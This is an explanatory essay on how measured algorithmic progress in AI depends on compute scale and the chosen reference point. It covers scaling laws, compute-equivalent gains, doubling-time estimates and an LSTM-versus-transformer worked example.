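# How measured algorithmic progress in AI depends on compute scale and on the chosen reference level

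## How algorithmic progress is reduced to a single number

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is improvement that comes from better methods for building AI systems rather than from using more computing power. It includes new model designs, better training procedures and usually better training data, whose effect is hard to separate out. Researchers tend to report it as one number, either the factor by which the computing needed for a given performance has fallen or the number of months it takes for that requirement to halve. Forecasters then multiply this rate of progress by the growth in computing to project how capable future systems will be. This works if a better method reduces the computing needed by the same proportion in small and large training runs. For several important methods the proportion seems to change with scale, so the number depends on the scale at which it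 is measured.

### Compute, loss and scaling laws

Most of the evidence concerns language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. During training, an optimisation procedure runs the model over a large body of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and is roughly 6ND for a model with N parameters and D training tokens. Loss is the average error of the next-token predictions, so lower is better.

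Loss cannot fall to zero, because text is not fully predictable. For example, either "door" or "letter" could follow "she opened the". The part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove is called irreducible loss, and the rest is reducible loss. *Fast and Simplex* (2025), a paper on a new language-model component, equates irreducible loss with the entropy of natural text.

A scaling law describes how reducible loss shrinks as training runs grow. The standard one comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), often called the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced. Its research team trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and, as the replication attempt *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) restates it, fitted the results with

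L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the irreducible loss, the second term is the penalty for having a model of finite size, and the third is the penalty for finite data. If a developer divides every compute budget between N and D in the best possible way, the two penalties collapse into one term:

L = E + a/C^b

where C is training compute. The power b is the scaling exponent, and it sets how steeply the loss falls.

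Real constants make this concrete. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a study led from MIT, took the Chinchilla constants and solved for the compute needed to reach a loss L. They got 5.4 × 10¹⁹ / (L − 1.69)^6.5, with 1.69 as the floor. Some values from that formula:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5.4 × 10¹⁹ | 1.00 | 2.69 |
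| 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.70 | 2.39 |
| 5.4 × 10²¹ | 0.49 | 2.18 |
| 5.4 × 10²² | 0.35 | 2.04 |

Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible loss by 0.70, so halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute. Plotted against compute on logarithmic axes, reducible loss is a straight line with a downward slope of about 0.15, the scaling exponent.

### From a better algorithm to a doubling time

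Suppose a new training method reaches a loss of 2.39 with 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, where the old method needed 5.4 × 10²⁰. The new method's compute-equivalent gain is 3. In this literature, "algorithm" means everything about a training run except the amount of compute, including the architecture, the optimiser and even the split of the budget between parameters and data.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) gives a procedure for calculating the gain from techniques that developers apply after the main training run. Researchers train a model with compute C and measure its performance without the technique, then with it at the same C. They then estimate the compute C′ that would have been needed to reach the second, better performance without the technique. The gain is C′/C. A footnote adds that the result is relative to a model family, since the relation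 between compute and capability differs between families.

Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain. In the example, a run of 5.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP with the new method is equivalent to 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP with the old one, and reaches a loss of 2.28 instead of 2.39. The concept is appealing because it expresses hardware, money and ideas in one unit. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper about the consequences of very rapid AI progress, uses it to compare OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-4: physical training compute grew roughly 10,000-fold between them, and four years of algorithmic gains at 3× a year multiplied effective compute by about another 80.

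Algorithmic progress can be reduced to a single number by expressing it as a rate. If the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves every T months, the efficiency gain over a fixed starting point doubles every T months, and T is the doubling time. The gain grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) each year, which is about 1.7× for a doubling time of 16 months and about 2.8× for one of 8 months.

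### Holding performance fixed

The simplest way to find the rate of algorithmic progress is to pick a level of performance and measure how much less compute later systems need to reach it. Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this for image classification at OpenAI, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They used the performance of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks, as the fixed level. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, AlexNet had a top-5 accuracy of 79.1%, which means the right label was among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the pictures.

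Hernandez and Brown took mostly open-source re-implementations of well-known later networks, trained them largely with the suggested settings, and noted when each one first matched AlexNet. They calculated compute by multiplying the operations per image, the images per epoch (one pass through the training set), and the epochs until the match. GoogLeNet needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet, ShuffleNet v2 needed 25 times less, and EfficientNet-b0, the 2019 endpoint, needed 44 times less. EfficientNet's advantage came mostly from needing 22 times fewer epochs, and each epoch took half the operations. The 44-fold fall in compute between 2012 and 2019 is equivalent to efficiency doubling every 16 months. Hernandez and Brown compared it with the 11-fold gain that Moore's law, the historical trend in chip density, would have given over the same years.

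The 44× figure is sensitive to details of the training runs. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs, and the remaining 28 epochs added only 0.3 points. Hernandez and Brown calculate that the figure would have been 30× if the original run had stopped at epoch 62. They also smoothed the learning-rate schedule of the newer networks, which often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four without meaningfully changing final accuracy.

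They worried that the rate might depend heavily on the chosen level. A rougher check at the accuracy of ResNet-50, a stronger network, gave a 10-fold fall in compute and an efficiency doubling time of 17 months, and they were surprised that this was so close to their first estimate. Progress was faster in machine translation than in image recognition. The compute needed to match a 2014 translation system fell 61-fold in three years, which means efficiency doubled every six months.

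### Fitting a model to many historical systems

For language models, the fixed-level method has too little data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) tried it in *Algorithmic progress in language models* with three reference systems, looking for later models that matched Megatron-LM, GPT-2 or Gopher with less compute. The doubling times were 14.9, 5.9 and 6.9 months. They relied on a statistical model instead, because the estimates varied by a factor of 2.5 with the choice of reference and each came from only a handful of models.

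They collected more than 400 language models from around 200 papers, with test results on three long-established text collections: WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank. About 231 of the models came with everything the analysis required, namely a test score, a publication date, a parameter count and the size of the training dataset. They then took the Chinchilla formula and let time into it. A model published in year Y behaves as though it had more parameters than it really has:

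N_eff = N × exp(α′(Y − Y₀))

where Y₀ is a reference year and α′ a growth rate to estimate. Training data get the same treatment, with a rate of their own. Because compute is proportional to parameters times data, the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute.

The paper's rounded estimates imply that effective data doubled about every nine months and effective parameters about every twelve years, so effective compute, which combines the two, doubled in a little under nine months. Neither rate is statistically distinguishable from zero by itself, but their total is, because in refits to resampled data one rate rises when the other falls and the total stays positive. Across those refits, the median doubling time for effective compute was 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 specifications, and the ten that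 best predicted held-out models gave a median of 7.8 months. The result is therefore usually summarized as a doubling time of "about eight months", or growth of 2.8× a year.

Ho and colleagues also extrapolated their rate from 2014 to 2023 and got a total gain of 22,000×, though they called this extrapolation naive. They estimated that physical training compute had grown about a million-fold, so effective compute had grown about 22 billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, more of that growth came from added compute than from better algorithms. Later writers are not always careful with the dates. Gundlach and colleagues, for example, attach the 22,000× to 2012–2023, but 2.8× a year over eleven years would come to more than 90,000×.

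A long extrapolation also magnifies the uncertainty in the rate. Nine years of progress give a gain of about 190× at the slow end of the confidence interval and about 17 million× at the fast end. The interval does not cover mistakes in the form of the model. In a newsletter post for the research organisation Epoch AI, one of the paper's co-authors later conceded that the model treats software quality as depending only on the date, which assumes that all laboratories have equally good algorithms at any given time. He cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting for this could make the rate as much as nine times slower, and calls it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

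Both measurements are now out of date. The first includes image classifiers only up to 2019, and the second includes language models only up to 2023. The second also leaves out everything developers do to a model after pre-training. The numbers are still in use, however. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) takes the 8.4-month figure as one of its four estimates of efficiency progress.

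### The parallel shift

Both methods give a general rate only by assuming that an algorithm's compute-equivalent gain is the same at every compute scale. If the old scaling law is E + a/C^b, where C is compute, a new algorithm with a gain of k then follows E + a/(kC)^b, with the same floor E and exponent b. On the logarithmic graph, this shifts the straight line sideways by a fixed distance, and the improvement is called scale-invariant. If the new line is steeper or shallower than the old one, the horizontal distance between them changes with compute, and the improvement is scale-dependent.

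Hernandez and Brown measured savings at the level of AlexNet, a small training run by later standards, and then assumed that the same savings applied to much larger runs. They multiplied the 25-fold saving up to 2018 by the 300,000-fold growth of the largest training runs to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. They labelled this step as more speculative than the rest, and they advised looking at the whole graph of the scaling law instead of a single ratio where old methods would need absurd amounts of compute to catch up. Ho and colleagues built the assumption into their equation, in which the multiplier on N depends on the date but not on the size of the model.

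The assumption was a reasonable starting point. *Fast and Simplex* cites recent studies in which most proposed modelling and optimisation techniques shifted the error without changing the exponent. Ho and colleagues also tested the assumption by fitting variants in which the exponents changed over the years. A variant with progress only through the exponents predicted held-out models about as badly as variants with no algorithmic progress. A variant with both kinds of progress predicted as well as their chosen model (both had a mean squared error of 0.0486), but most of its progress came from the sideways shift, and they concluded that changes in the exponents had been negligible.

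That tie is weak evidence, though, because it means only that the data were not enough to tell whether there is some scale dependence or none. Around 80% of the models with known compute lay between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, and Ho and colleagues say that over much of this range their method struggles to distinguish two published scaling laws with very different exponents. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) later used other data to measure both the fall in compute at fixed capability and the rise in capability at fixed compute, but it had too few starting models across different orders of magnitude to examine scale dependence.

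Ho and colleagues acknowledged that they had not observed a gain of 22,000×, their largest figure, or even of 10,000×, anywhere in their dataset. They gave the neglect of scale dependence as a specific reason for caution. They thought that some tricks, such as a particular tokeniser (the component that cuts text into tokens) or a choice of training settings, may stop helping as models grow, while recent innovations may do little or nothing for a small model. Older architectures can even be more efficient at small scale. They wrote that they had no compelling evidence that a developer could match a much larger model by applying the full set of modern methods to an extremely small one.

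If the shift were parallel everywhere, that evidence should be easy to produce by taking a small modern model, undoing the past decade's innovations one at a time, and measuring how much extra compute each reversal requires. Gundlach and colleagues ran such experiments. In the current text of their paper (the first version, from November 2025, has different figures in several places), the gains they could find at small scale come to less than 100×, even including published estimates for innovations they did not test themselves. That is short of 22,000× by a factor of more than 200, and they propose that most of the missing factor comes from a few innovations that save more as compute grows.

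## The gain as a function of compute, performance threshold and baseline

The saving from a scale-dependent improvement is a function of compute. Gundlach and colleagues define the gain function f from an old algorithm A to a new algorithm A′ so that a model trained with A on compute C performs as well as a model trained with A′ on compute C/f(C). A multiplier is the value of f at one value of C. For example, the multiplier of A′ relative to a model trained with A on 10²⁰ FLOP is f(10²⁰).

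A gain function compares two algorithms, while a multiplier compares an algorithm with one particular model. The factor of 44 between AlexNet and EfficientNet is a multiplier, so it describes the two algorithms in general only if their gain function is flat. A measurement at one point cannot show whether the function is flat.

Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, build the same function starting from the loss. They study variants of the transformer, the neural-network design behind most current language models. For each loss, they divide the compute a standard transformer needs by the compute the variant needs. They then replace each loss on the horizontal axis with the compute at which the standard transformer reaches it, which makes the ratio a function of the old algorithm's compute.

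### Parallel, diverging and crossing curves, and plateaus

If a change shifts the curve in parallel on a logarithmic graph of reducible loss against compute, the gain is the same at every level of compute. Chen and colleagues found, for example, that a transformer with more layers for its width stayed about 1.08 times as efficient as the standard shape throughout the range they tested.

Parallel curves can look as though they are converging if the loss axis is not logarithmic. With the Chinchilla constants, the threefold gain from the earlier example lowers the loss by 0.11 at 5.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP but by only 0.05 at 5.4 × 10²² FLOP. The compute gain is a factor of three in both cases, but the loss difference shrinks because less reducible loss is left to remove. A narrowing gap in loss is therefore not evidence that the compute gain is shrinking.

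If the new curve is steeper, the gain grows with compute. The best-performing variant in the same study changes how blocks of layers connect and adds layers partway through training. Its multiplier over the standard transformer rose from 1.30 at 10¹⁸ FLOP to 1.55 at 10²⁰ FLOP. The same reasoning applies to benchmark scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* treats capability as a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Raising the whole line saves the same factor of compute at every capability level, but if the line becomes steeper, the factor depends on the level.

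Two straight lines with different slopes must also cross somewhere. On one side of the crossing the gain is below 1, so the new algorithm needs more compute than the old one. The practical importance of this depends on where the crossing lies. It may be at a scale too small to matter, or at one so large that nobody can afford the scales where the new algorithm needs less compute.

Poor tuning can also produce the apparent shape of a gain function. One of Chen and colleagues' variants lost its advantage in the scaling exponent when they trained it with the settings that suited the standard transformer. Since "algorithm" here includes the training settings, the badly tuned variant is strictly a different algorithm with its own gain function. A gain function attributed to an architecture therefore depends partly on how well both sides of the comparison were tuned.

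The remaining case is a plateau, where the old algorithm's loss levels off at some value P while the new algorithm's loss continues to fall. As the target loss approaches P from above, the compute the old algorithm needs rises without limit, and so does the gain. Below P, no amount of compute is enough for the old algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues call the gain function undefined at such thresholds, or say informally that the old algorithm would need infinite compute.

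Whether the gain becomes infinite at a finite budget depends on which algorithm's compute is the input. If it is the old algorithm's compute, the gain is always finite, because any budget takes the old algorithm to some loss above P, and the new algorithm can match that loss. As the old algorithm's compute grows, the new algorithm's matching budget eventually hardly changes, so the gain rises almost in proportion to the old algorithm's compute. If the input is the new algorithm's compute, the gain becomes infinite at the finite budget that takes the new algorithm to P.

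When data is limited, an algorithm may be unable to reach a given loss however much compute is spent on larger models. Chen and colleagues trained models for ten passes over the same 100 million tokens. Some of these were looped transformers, which apply one block of layers several times in a row. With the number of loops and the regularisation (which discourages a model from memorising its training text) held fixed, the loss fell to a minimum as they spent more compute on larger models, and then rose as the models overfitted. More loops gave a lower minimum. The version with fewer loops therefore cannot reach a loss between two of these minima, and the compute-equivalent gain between the two versions is undefined at that loss. Retuning the regularisation for each model size reduced the problem, so the limit depends on the whole training recipe and not just the architecture.

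A less clear-cut example comes from recommender systems at Meta. *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Ding, Course and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways for a model to use a person's history on a platform. Self-attention relates all the events in the history to one another. Cross-attention takes less compute because it relates only a smaller set of items, such as the candidates for recommendation, to the history. With cross-attention, the error in predicting what people consume was 0.14% below that of a three-layer model at both nine and twelve layers. With self-attention, the reduction grew from 0.38% at nine layers to 0.46% at twelve. On a second measure, cross-attention still improved slightly, from 0.15% to 0.17%. Four depths are too few to tell whether cross-attention stops improving or only improves more slowly.

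### Deriving the gain between two power laws

For two algorithms that both follow a power law, the gain function has a short formula. Let a be the scaling exponent of the old algorithm and b that of the new one, with coefficients A and B. (In the Chinchilla formula earlier, a was a coefficient.) Assume that both have the same irreducible loss E:

L = E + A·C^(−a) for the old algorithm

L = E + B·C^(−b) for the new algorithm

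Choose a target loss and write R for its reducible part, L − E. Solving each equation for compute gives

C_old = (A/R)^(1/a) and C_new = (B/R)^(1/b)

and the gain is the ratio of the two:

gain = C_old/C_new = [A^(1/a) / B^(1/b)] · R^(−(1/a − 1/b))

This is the gain as a function of the performance threshold. To express it as a function of compute instead, set the two reducible losses equal, A·C_old^(−a) = B·C_new^(−b), and eliminate one of the two compute levels. The gain can then take either of two forms:

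gain = (A/B)^(1/a) · C_new^(b/a − 1)

gain = (A/B)^(1/b) · C_old^(1 − a/b)

If the exponents a and b are equal, the gain is (A/B)^(1/a) at every level of compute, which is the parallel shift. The gain grows with compute if b is larger than a and shrinks if b is smaller.

The coefficients are easier to interpret through the crossing point. Let C× be the compute at which the two curves meet. The formulas then simplify to

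gain = (C_new/C×)^(b/a − 1) = (C_old/C×)^(1 − a/b)

so the gain depends only on the two exponents and on how far above the crossing the training run lies.

Ding and colleagues consider the special case of equal coefficients and no irreducible loss. They find that if the new exponent is k times the old one, the old model needs compute C^k to match what the new model achieves with C. Doubling the exponent would square the compute requirement. The formula is correct under its assumptions, but equal coefficients mean that the two curves cross at C = 1 whatever the unit of C, so changing the unit from FLOP to trillions of FLOP would change the predicted gain. Estimating where the curves cross for real pairs of algorithms requires data.

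The gain is also a power law only if the floor is shared, because otherwise the irreducible loss E would not cancel. Gundlach and colleagues found some support for this assumption when they fitted E separately for three architectures and got a value close to 1.9 each time. Ding and colleagues set E to zero for convenience, and show that this makes a fitted exponent too small by multiplying it by 1 − E/L. For a loss L of 4.4 and a floor E of 1.9, this factor is 0.57. Exponents from studies that treat the floor differently therefore do not belong in the same formula.

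### A worked example with LSTMs and transformers

Gundlach and colleagues fitted power laws to two designs for language models. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. It was a standard design for language modelling before the transformer appeared in 2017. A transformer instead lets each token draw directly on all the earlier tokens in its context. From small training runs, with an irreducible loss of 1.9, the current version of the paper gives these fits:

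reducible loss of the LSTM = 39.7 · C^(−0.067)

reducible loss of the modern transformer = 86.2 · C^(−0.093)

The transformer has the larger coefficient, which counts against it, and the larger exponent, which counts in its favour. The two fits cross at about 9 × 10¹² FLOP, at a loss of 7.3. That is a tiny training run, well below the region of the fit, so the crossing is useful for the arithmetic but says little about real models of that size. Above it, the formulas give the following:

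| Loss | Reducible loss | LSTM compute (FLOP) | Transformer compute (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.30 | 3.40 | 8.5 × 10¹⁵ | 1.25 × 10¹⁵ | 6.8× |
| 4.40 | 2.50 | 8.4 × 10¹⁷ | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ | 25× |
| 3.21 | 1.31 | 1.3 × 10²² | 3.6 × 10¹⁹ | 365× |
| 2.66 | 0.76 | 4.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²² | 3,600× |

The gain grows as the transformer's compute to the power 0.39, or as the LSTM's compute to the power 0.28. A tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the gain by 2.4 for the transformer's compute and by 1.9 for the LSTM's. The gain changes even more steeply with the performance threshold, increasing 18-fold when the reducible loss is halved.

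For the first two rows, Gundlach and colleagues report gains of 7.9× and 29× in the current text (6.28× and 26× in the first version, from November 2025). Rounding alone could explain why the published fits give slightly less than the current figures. An LSTM exponent of 0.0666, which still rounds to 0.067, would raise the gain from 6.8× to 8.5× in the first row and from 3,600× to about 5,100× in the last. With exponents this small, inverting the power law means raising a number to roughly the fifteenth power, so a difference in the fourth decimal place of an exponent noticeably changes the gain.

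Only the 6.8× in the table's first row compares the two designs at a loss that both reached. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs in the first version stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the model sizes in the current text imply that the largest run used about that much. The LSTM compute in the second row is about eight times greater, so the 25× depends on extrapolating the LSTM's line by a little under one order of magnitude. The 3,600× depends on extrapolating it by more than eight orders of magnitude.

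### Whose compute is the reference?

The last two rows of the table both give the gain "at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP", the level at which Gundlach and colleagues state their headline figures, but they differ in which model uses that much compute. If the LSTM does, the transformer can match it with 365 times less. If the transformer does, the LSTM needs 3,600 times more to match it. The two gains differ by a factor of about ten, although they come from the same two fits.

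For two power laws, the gain at a given compute level indexed by the new algorithm's compute exactly equals the gain indexed by the old algorithm's compute, raised to the power b/a. Here b/a is 1.39, so a gain of 365 indexed by the old algorithm's compute becomes about 3,600 when indexed by the new algorithm's. The choice of index hardly matters when the exponents are close. For example, the rise from 1.30 to 1.55 that Chen and colleagues measured corresponds to a b/a of about 1.04, and switching conventions would change their 1.55 only to about 1.58.

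Gundlach and colleagues' formal definition uses the old algorithm's compute, since C is the compute used to train the model with A. Their formula for the move from Kaplan to Chinchilla allocation (the 2020 and 2022 rules for dividing a compute budget between model size and training data) does the same. The headline figures for LSTMs appear to use the new algorithm's compute instead. The paper reports a gain of 1,309× from the LSTM to what it calls the Retro Transformer, a model with several later refinements removed. The published fit for that model, 74.9 · C^(−0.089), gives about 1,400× if 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is the transformer's compute and about 234× if it is the LSTM's. Rounding can explain the difference between 1,309 and 1,400, but hardly the more than fivefold difference between 1,309 and 234.

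The paper's total of 3,360× is close to the table's 3,600× by coincidence, so it is not further confirmation. The total combines several improvements, including mixture of experts (a design in which each token activates only some of the model's parameters), while the 3,600× covers only the change from the LSTM to a modern transformer without mixture of experts.

Using the transformer's compute makes sense for the historical question of how much compute an older design would have needed to match the large models of the 2020s. Those models are transformers, and their compute is known or can be estimated. Epoch AI also reads the paper this way, placing the first version's 6.3× at 10¹⁵ FLOP and its 26× at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, which are transformer budgets. The formal definition instead measures how little compute a new method would need to reproduce an existing model. That is more relevant to how soon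 a small laboratory could replicate a given system, and here it gives a much smaller number.

### Choosing the compute, the threshold and the algorithm

A multiplier depends on a reference algorithm, which determines the pair of curves, and on a point along them. Researchers can fix the point by choosing a reference threshold or a reference compute. A threshold is enough on its own because it determines how much compute each algorithm needs. If researchers choose a reference compute, they also need to state which algorithm uses it. For example, "A modern transformer needs about 25 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a loss of 4.4 on this dataset" is a complete claim, but "the transformer is 3,600 times more efficient at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP" doesn't specify which algorithm uses that compute.

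The choice of reference algorithm can change the result on its own. At 10²⁰ FLOP, the best variant in Chen and colleagues' study has a multiplier of 1.55 relative to the standard transformer, and 1.16 relative to a variant that has the same modified connections between blocks but does not add layers during training. The lower figure isolates the effect of adding layers during training, while the higher one also includes the effect of the other changes.

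These figures are consistent, because the intermediate variant is 1.34 times as efficient as the standard transformer, and 1.34 × 1.16 is 1.55. The gains multiply because all three comparisons are at the same loss, so the intermediate variant's compute cancels. They don't multiply this way if each gain is measured at the same compute and the gains depend on scale.

Mixture of experts can illustrate the failure. Gundlach and colleagues estimate from published comparisons that its training gain is at most 2×. If the gain is exactly 2× at every scale, adding mixture of experts to the modern transformer in the table makes it perform as well with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP as the original does with 2.6 × 10²² FLOP. The original transformer's gain over the LSTM is about 4,700× at 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, compared with 3,600× at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, so the combined gain is 9,400×. Mixture of experts therefore gives a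 2× gain over the original transformer but multiplies the gain over the LSTM by 2.6. If the loss were held fixed instead, the factor would be exactly 2 against either baseline.

An older, less efficient reference algorithm thus adds a constant head start to the total. If its scaling exponent is also lower, it magnifies every later improvement measured at a fixed compute budget, including improvements unrelated to scale. The same research therefore looks more valuable when measured against a more distant baseline. How this affects measured rates of progress over time is a separate question.

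### The parallel with algorithms in computer science

Computer scientists have long known that the gain from a better algorithm can depend on the size of the input, n. They classify algorithms by how the number of steps grows with n. Replacing an algorithm that takes n² steps with one that takes n steps reduces the number of steps by a factor of 100 when n is 100 and by a factor of a million when n is a million, so no single speed-up describes the improvement.

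In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) measured this kind of progress in 113 families of algorithms, which they assembled from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. The algorithms in each family find exact solutions to the same problem. For each improvement, they divided the number of steps the old algorithm takes on an input of size n by the number the new one takes. Nearest-neighbour search, which finds the stored item most similar to a query, improved by a factor of 15 for an input size of 100 and by a factor of about 4 million for an input size of 100 million. A change from n steps to log₂ n steps would give these figures.

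To compare algorithms with hardware, Sherry and Thompson converted the gains for 110 of the families into average yearly rates:

| Problem size | Median improvement per year | Share of families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

The median algorithm family overtakes hardware only at a problem size of about 1.06 trillion, so whether algorithms or chips contributed more to computing depends on the size of the problem. Every row uses the same history of discoveries with a different reference point.

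Problem size in this comparison corresponds more closely to the performance threshold than to compute. Both algorithms solve the same problem, just as two language models reach the same loss, and their step counts correspond to the two compute budgets. Sherry and Thompson also considered measuring how much larger a problem the new algorithm can solve with the same resources, but decided against it because it would have required assumptions about the available computing power. The equivalent measure in AI is the extra capability that a better method gives at a fixed training budget.

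An algorithm can have a better growth rate but such a large constant factor that its curve crosses a competing algorithm's only at impractically large problem sizes. The standard example is the Coppersmith–Winograd method for multiplying matrices, published in 1990. Sherry and Thompson know of no implementation of it, but they found that such cases are exceptions. In the 65% of families where they could reconstruct the full step counts, including the constants made almost no difference to the measured progress. They add that the remaining families may be less favourable, since complicated algorithms tend to have both larger constants and step counts that are harder to reconstruct. Constants can matter much more in scaling laws. For the LSTM and the transformer, ignoring the coefficients and assuming that the curves cross at 1 FLOP would turn the gain of 3,600× into one of about 380 million.

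The analogy with sorting algorithms is imperfect because a scaling exponent is fitted to a limited set of training runs and may not hold beyond them, whereas a sorting algorithm's growth rate can be proven for inputs of any size.

Sherry and Thompson also counted improvements as zero when they had no practical use. For example, if an algorithm that needs 2ⁿ steps replaces one that needs 2²ⁿ, the gain for an input of a billion items is a factor of 2 to the power of a billion, but no computer can run either algorithm at that size. Their rule would not eliminate the 3,600× gain over the LSTM, because the transformer's compute budget is feasible and the LSTM's, at 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is only about five times what Chen and colleagues describe as the budget of a modern pretraining run. Someone could in principle train that LSTM to check the figure, but the largest LSTM used in the fit took several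 hundred million times less compute.

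## Improvements whose gains grow with scale

Extrapolating the LSTM's line over eight orders of magnitude makes sense only if the line stays shallow, which depends on why LSTMs gain less from extra compute than transformers do. The usual explanation is that LSTMs are worse at using distant earlier text to predict the next token. An LSTM rewrites its fixed-size summary of the text at every token, so it can use a name from 800 tokens ago only if the name has survived 800 rewrites, whereas a transformer can look the name up directly. On this account, small models of both kinds rely on the last few words, which LSTMs handle well, and transformers gain an advantage as models become good enough to benefit from more distant text.

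*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., OpenAI, 2020) found evidence of this pattern. It compared the loss of LSTMs and transformers at different positions in a 1,024-token context, after training both on the same web text. LSTMs matched transformers with the same number of parameters on early tokens but had higher loss on later ones. Because the comparison holds parameters fixed instead of compute, it doesn't give a compute-equivalent gain, but it does show that LSTMs fall behind where the explanation predicts.

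Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, also stress that a transformer can process all the tokens in a sequence at once, whereas an LSTM must process them one after another. This suits chips that do many operations in parallel, and it made large training runs practical. It can't explain a gain measured in FLOP, though, because parallel processing saves time without reducing the number of operations. The FLOP figures therefore leave out part of the transformer's value to developers.

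Their numerical estimate comes from translation results in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. In one comparison, a transformer trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP did at least as well as a competing system trained with 7.7 × 10¹⁹, or 23 times as much. In another, a larger transformer trained with 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP performed about as well as a system that used 52 times as much. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that the gain was between 20× and 50×. The two ratios don't establish that the gain grows with scale, because they come from separate comparisons and the competitor in the larger one was an ensemble of convolutional networks, not an LSTM. Training several models and combining their outputs takes a lot of compute for the accuracy it adds, which probably inflates the ratio.

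For speech, Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, fitted the slopes for LSTMs and transformers directly. They trained both on up to 23,000 hours of voice commands to predict short stretches of audio from what came before. Loss fell towards the same floor for both, and the reducible loss above that floor scaled with compute as C^(−0.167) for LSTMs and C^(−0.197) for transformers. Halving the reducible loss takes about 64 times the compute with an LSTM and 34 times with a transformer. By the formula for two power laws, the transformer's gain grows by a factor of about 1.5 for every tenfold increase in its own compute. The LSTM did better at small sizes, but Droppo and Elibol expected the transformer to overtake it as models grew.

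Not every comparison shows a difference in slope. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Bansal and colleagues compared transformers with an LSTM-transformer hybrid and found similar exponents. That study varied the amount of data instead of compute, and the transformer part could presumably still look up earlier tokens directly, so it was a weak test of how a pure LSTM would scale.

### The language-model experiments

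Gundlach and colleagues compared language models of the two designs by compute. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million (up to 11.2 million in the paper's first version, from November 2025) on C4, a large collection of web text, in sequences of 128 tokens. Each run used 40 tokens per parameter, about twice the usual recommendation, so that no model stopped before reaching its best loss for the compute. For each design, they took the lowest loss that any model reached at each level of compute and fitted a power law to those points. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 graphics processors, which Nvidia introduced in 2017.

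An experiment like this is only fair if the older design also gets good settings. The researchers used a one-layer LSTM, and a two-layer version did worse at every size. The 2017 LSTM recipe included dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network to prevent overfitting. Turning it off lowered the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9, and they left it off. For each architecture, they tried eight learning rates at each of 11 model widths, in short runs with 5% of the recommended data. They then fitted a trend through the best values and used it to choose the rate for each full run.

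Replacing the LSTM with the Retro Transformer accounts for most of the change in slope, raising the exponent from 0.067 to 0.089. Later refinements raise it only to 0.093. The 95% confidence intervals are no wider than ±0.001. The transformer's slope has outside support, since the first version of the paper reports that Porian and colleagues (2024) obtained exponents between 0.092 and 0.106 with the same tokeniser. The Chinchilla exponent is much larger, at about 0.154, but it comes from a different tokeniser and dataset.

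The narrow intervals reflect how well a straight line fits the measured points, but they are little evidence of how far the line continues. The first version fitted only points from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards. If the current version does the same, the LSTM's slope is estimated from points spanning about one order of magnitude of compute, because the largest LSTM used around 10¹⁷ FLOP.

The vocabulary is another reason for caution. A language model needs a table with one row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, which here has 50,257 tokens. In the widest LSTM, each row has 384 numbers, so the table accounts for about 19.3 million of the 20.5 million parameters and leaves about 1.2 million for the recurrent layer. The model also uses the table to score every possible next token, so most of its compute goes there too. In the widest transformer, more than half of the parameters are outside the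 table.

This balance would not hold at the scale of the extrapolation, because the table grows in proportion to the LSTM's width while the recurrent layer grows with the square of the width. In an LSTM trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, almost all the parameters would be recurrent. The small runs give no information about the slope at that scale, and the extrapolation could be wrong in either direction.

The short context of 128 tokens favours the LSTM, because it leaves little room for the weakness that Kaplan and colleagues found at later positions. Longer sequences might have widened the gap. However, the training settings handicap the LSTM by sending the error signal back through only 32 tokens at a time, which gives it no direct training in remembering anything for longer. The experiments don't separate these two effects.

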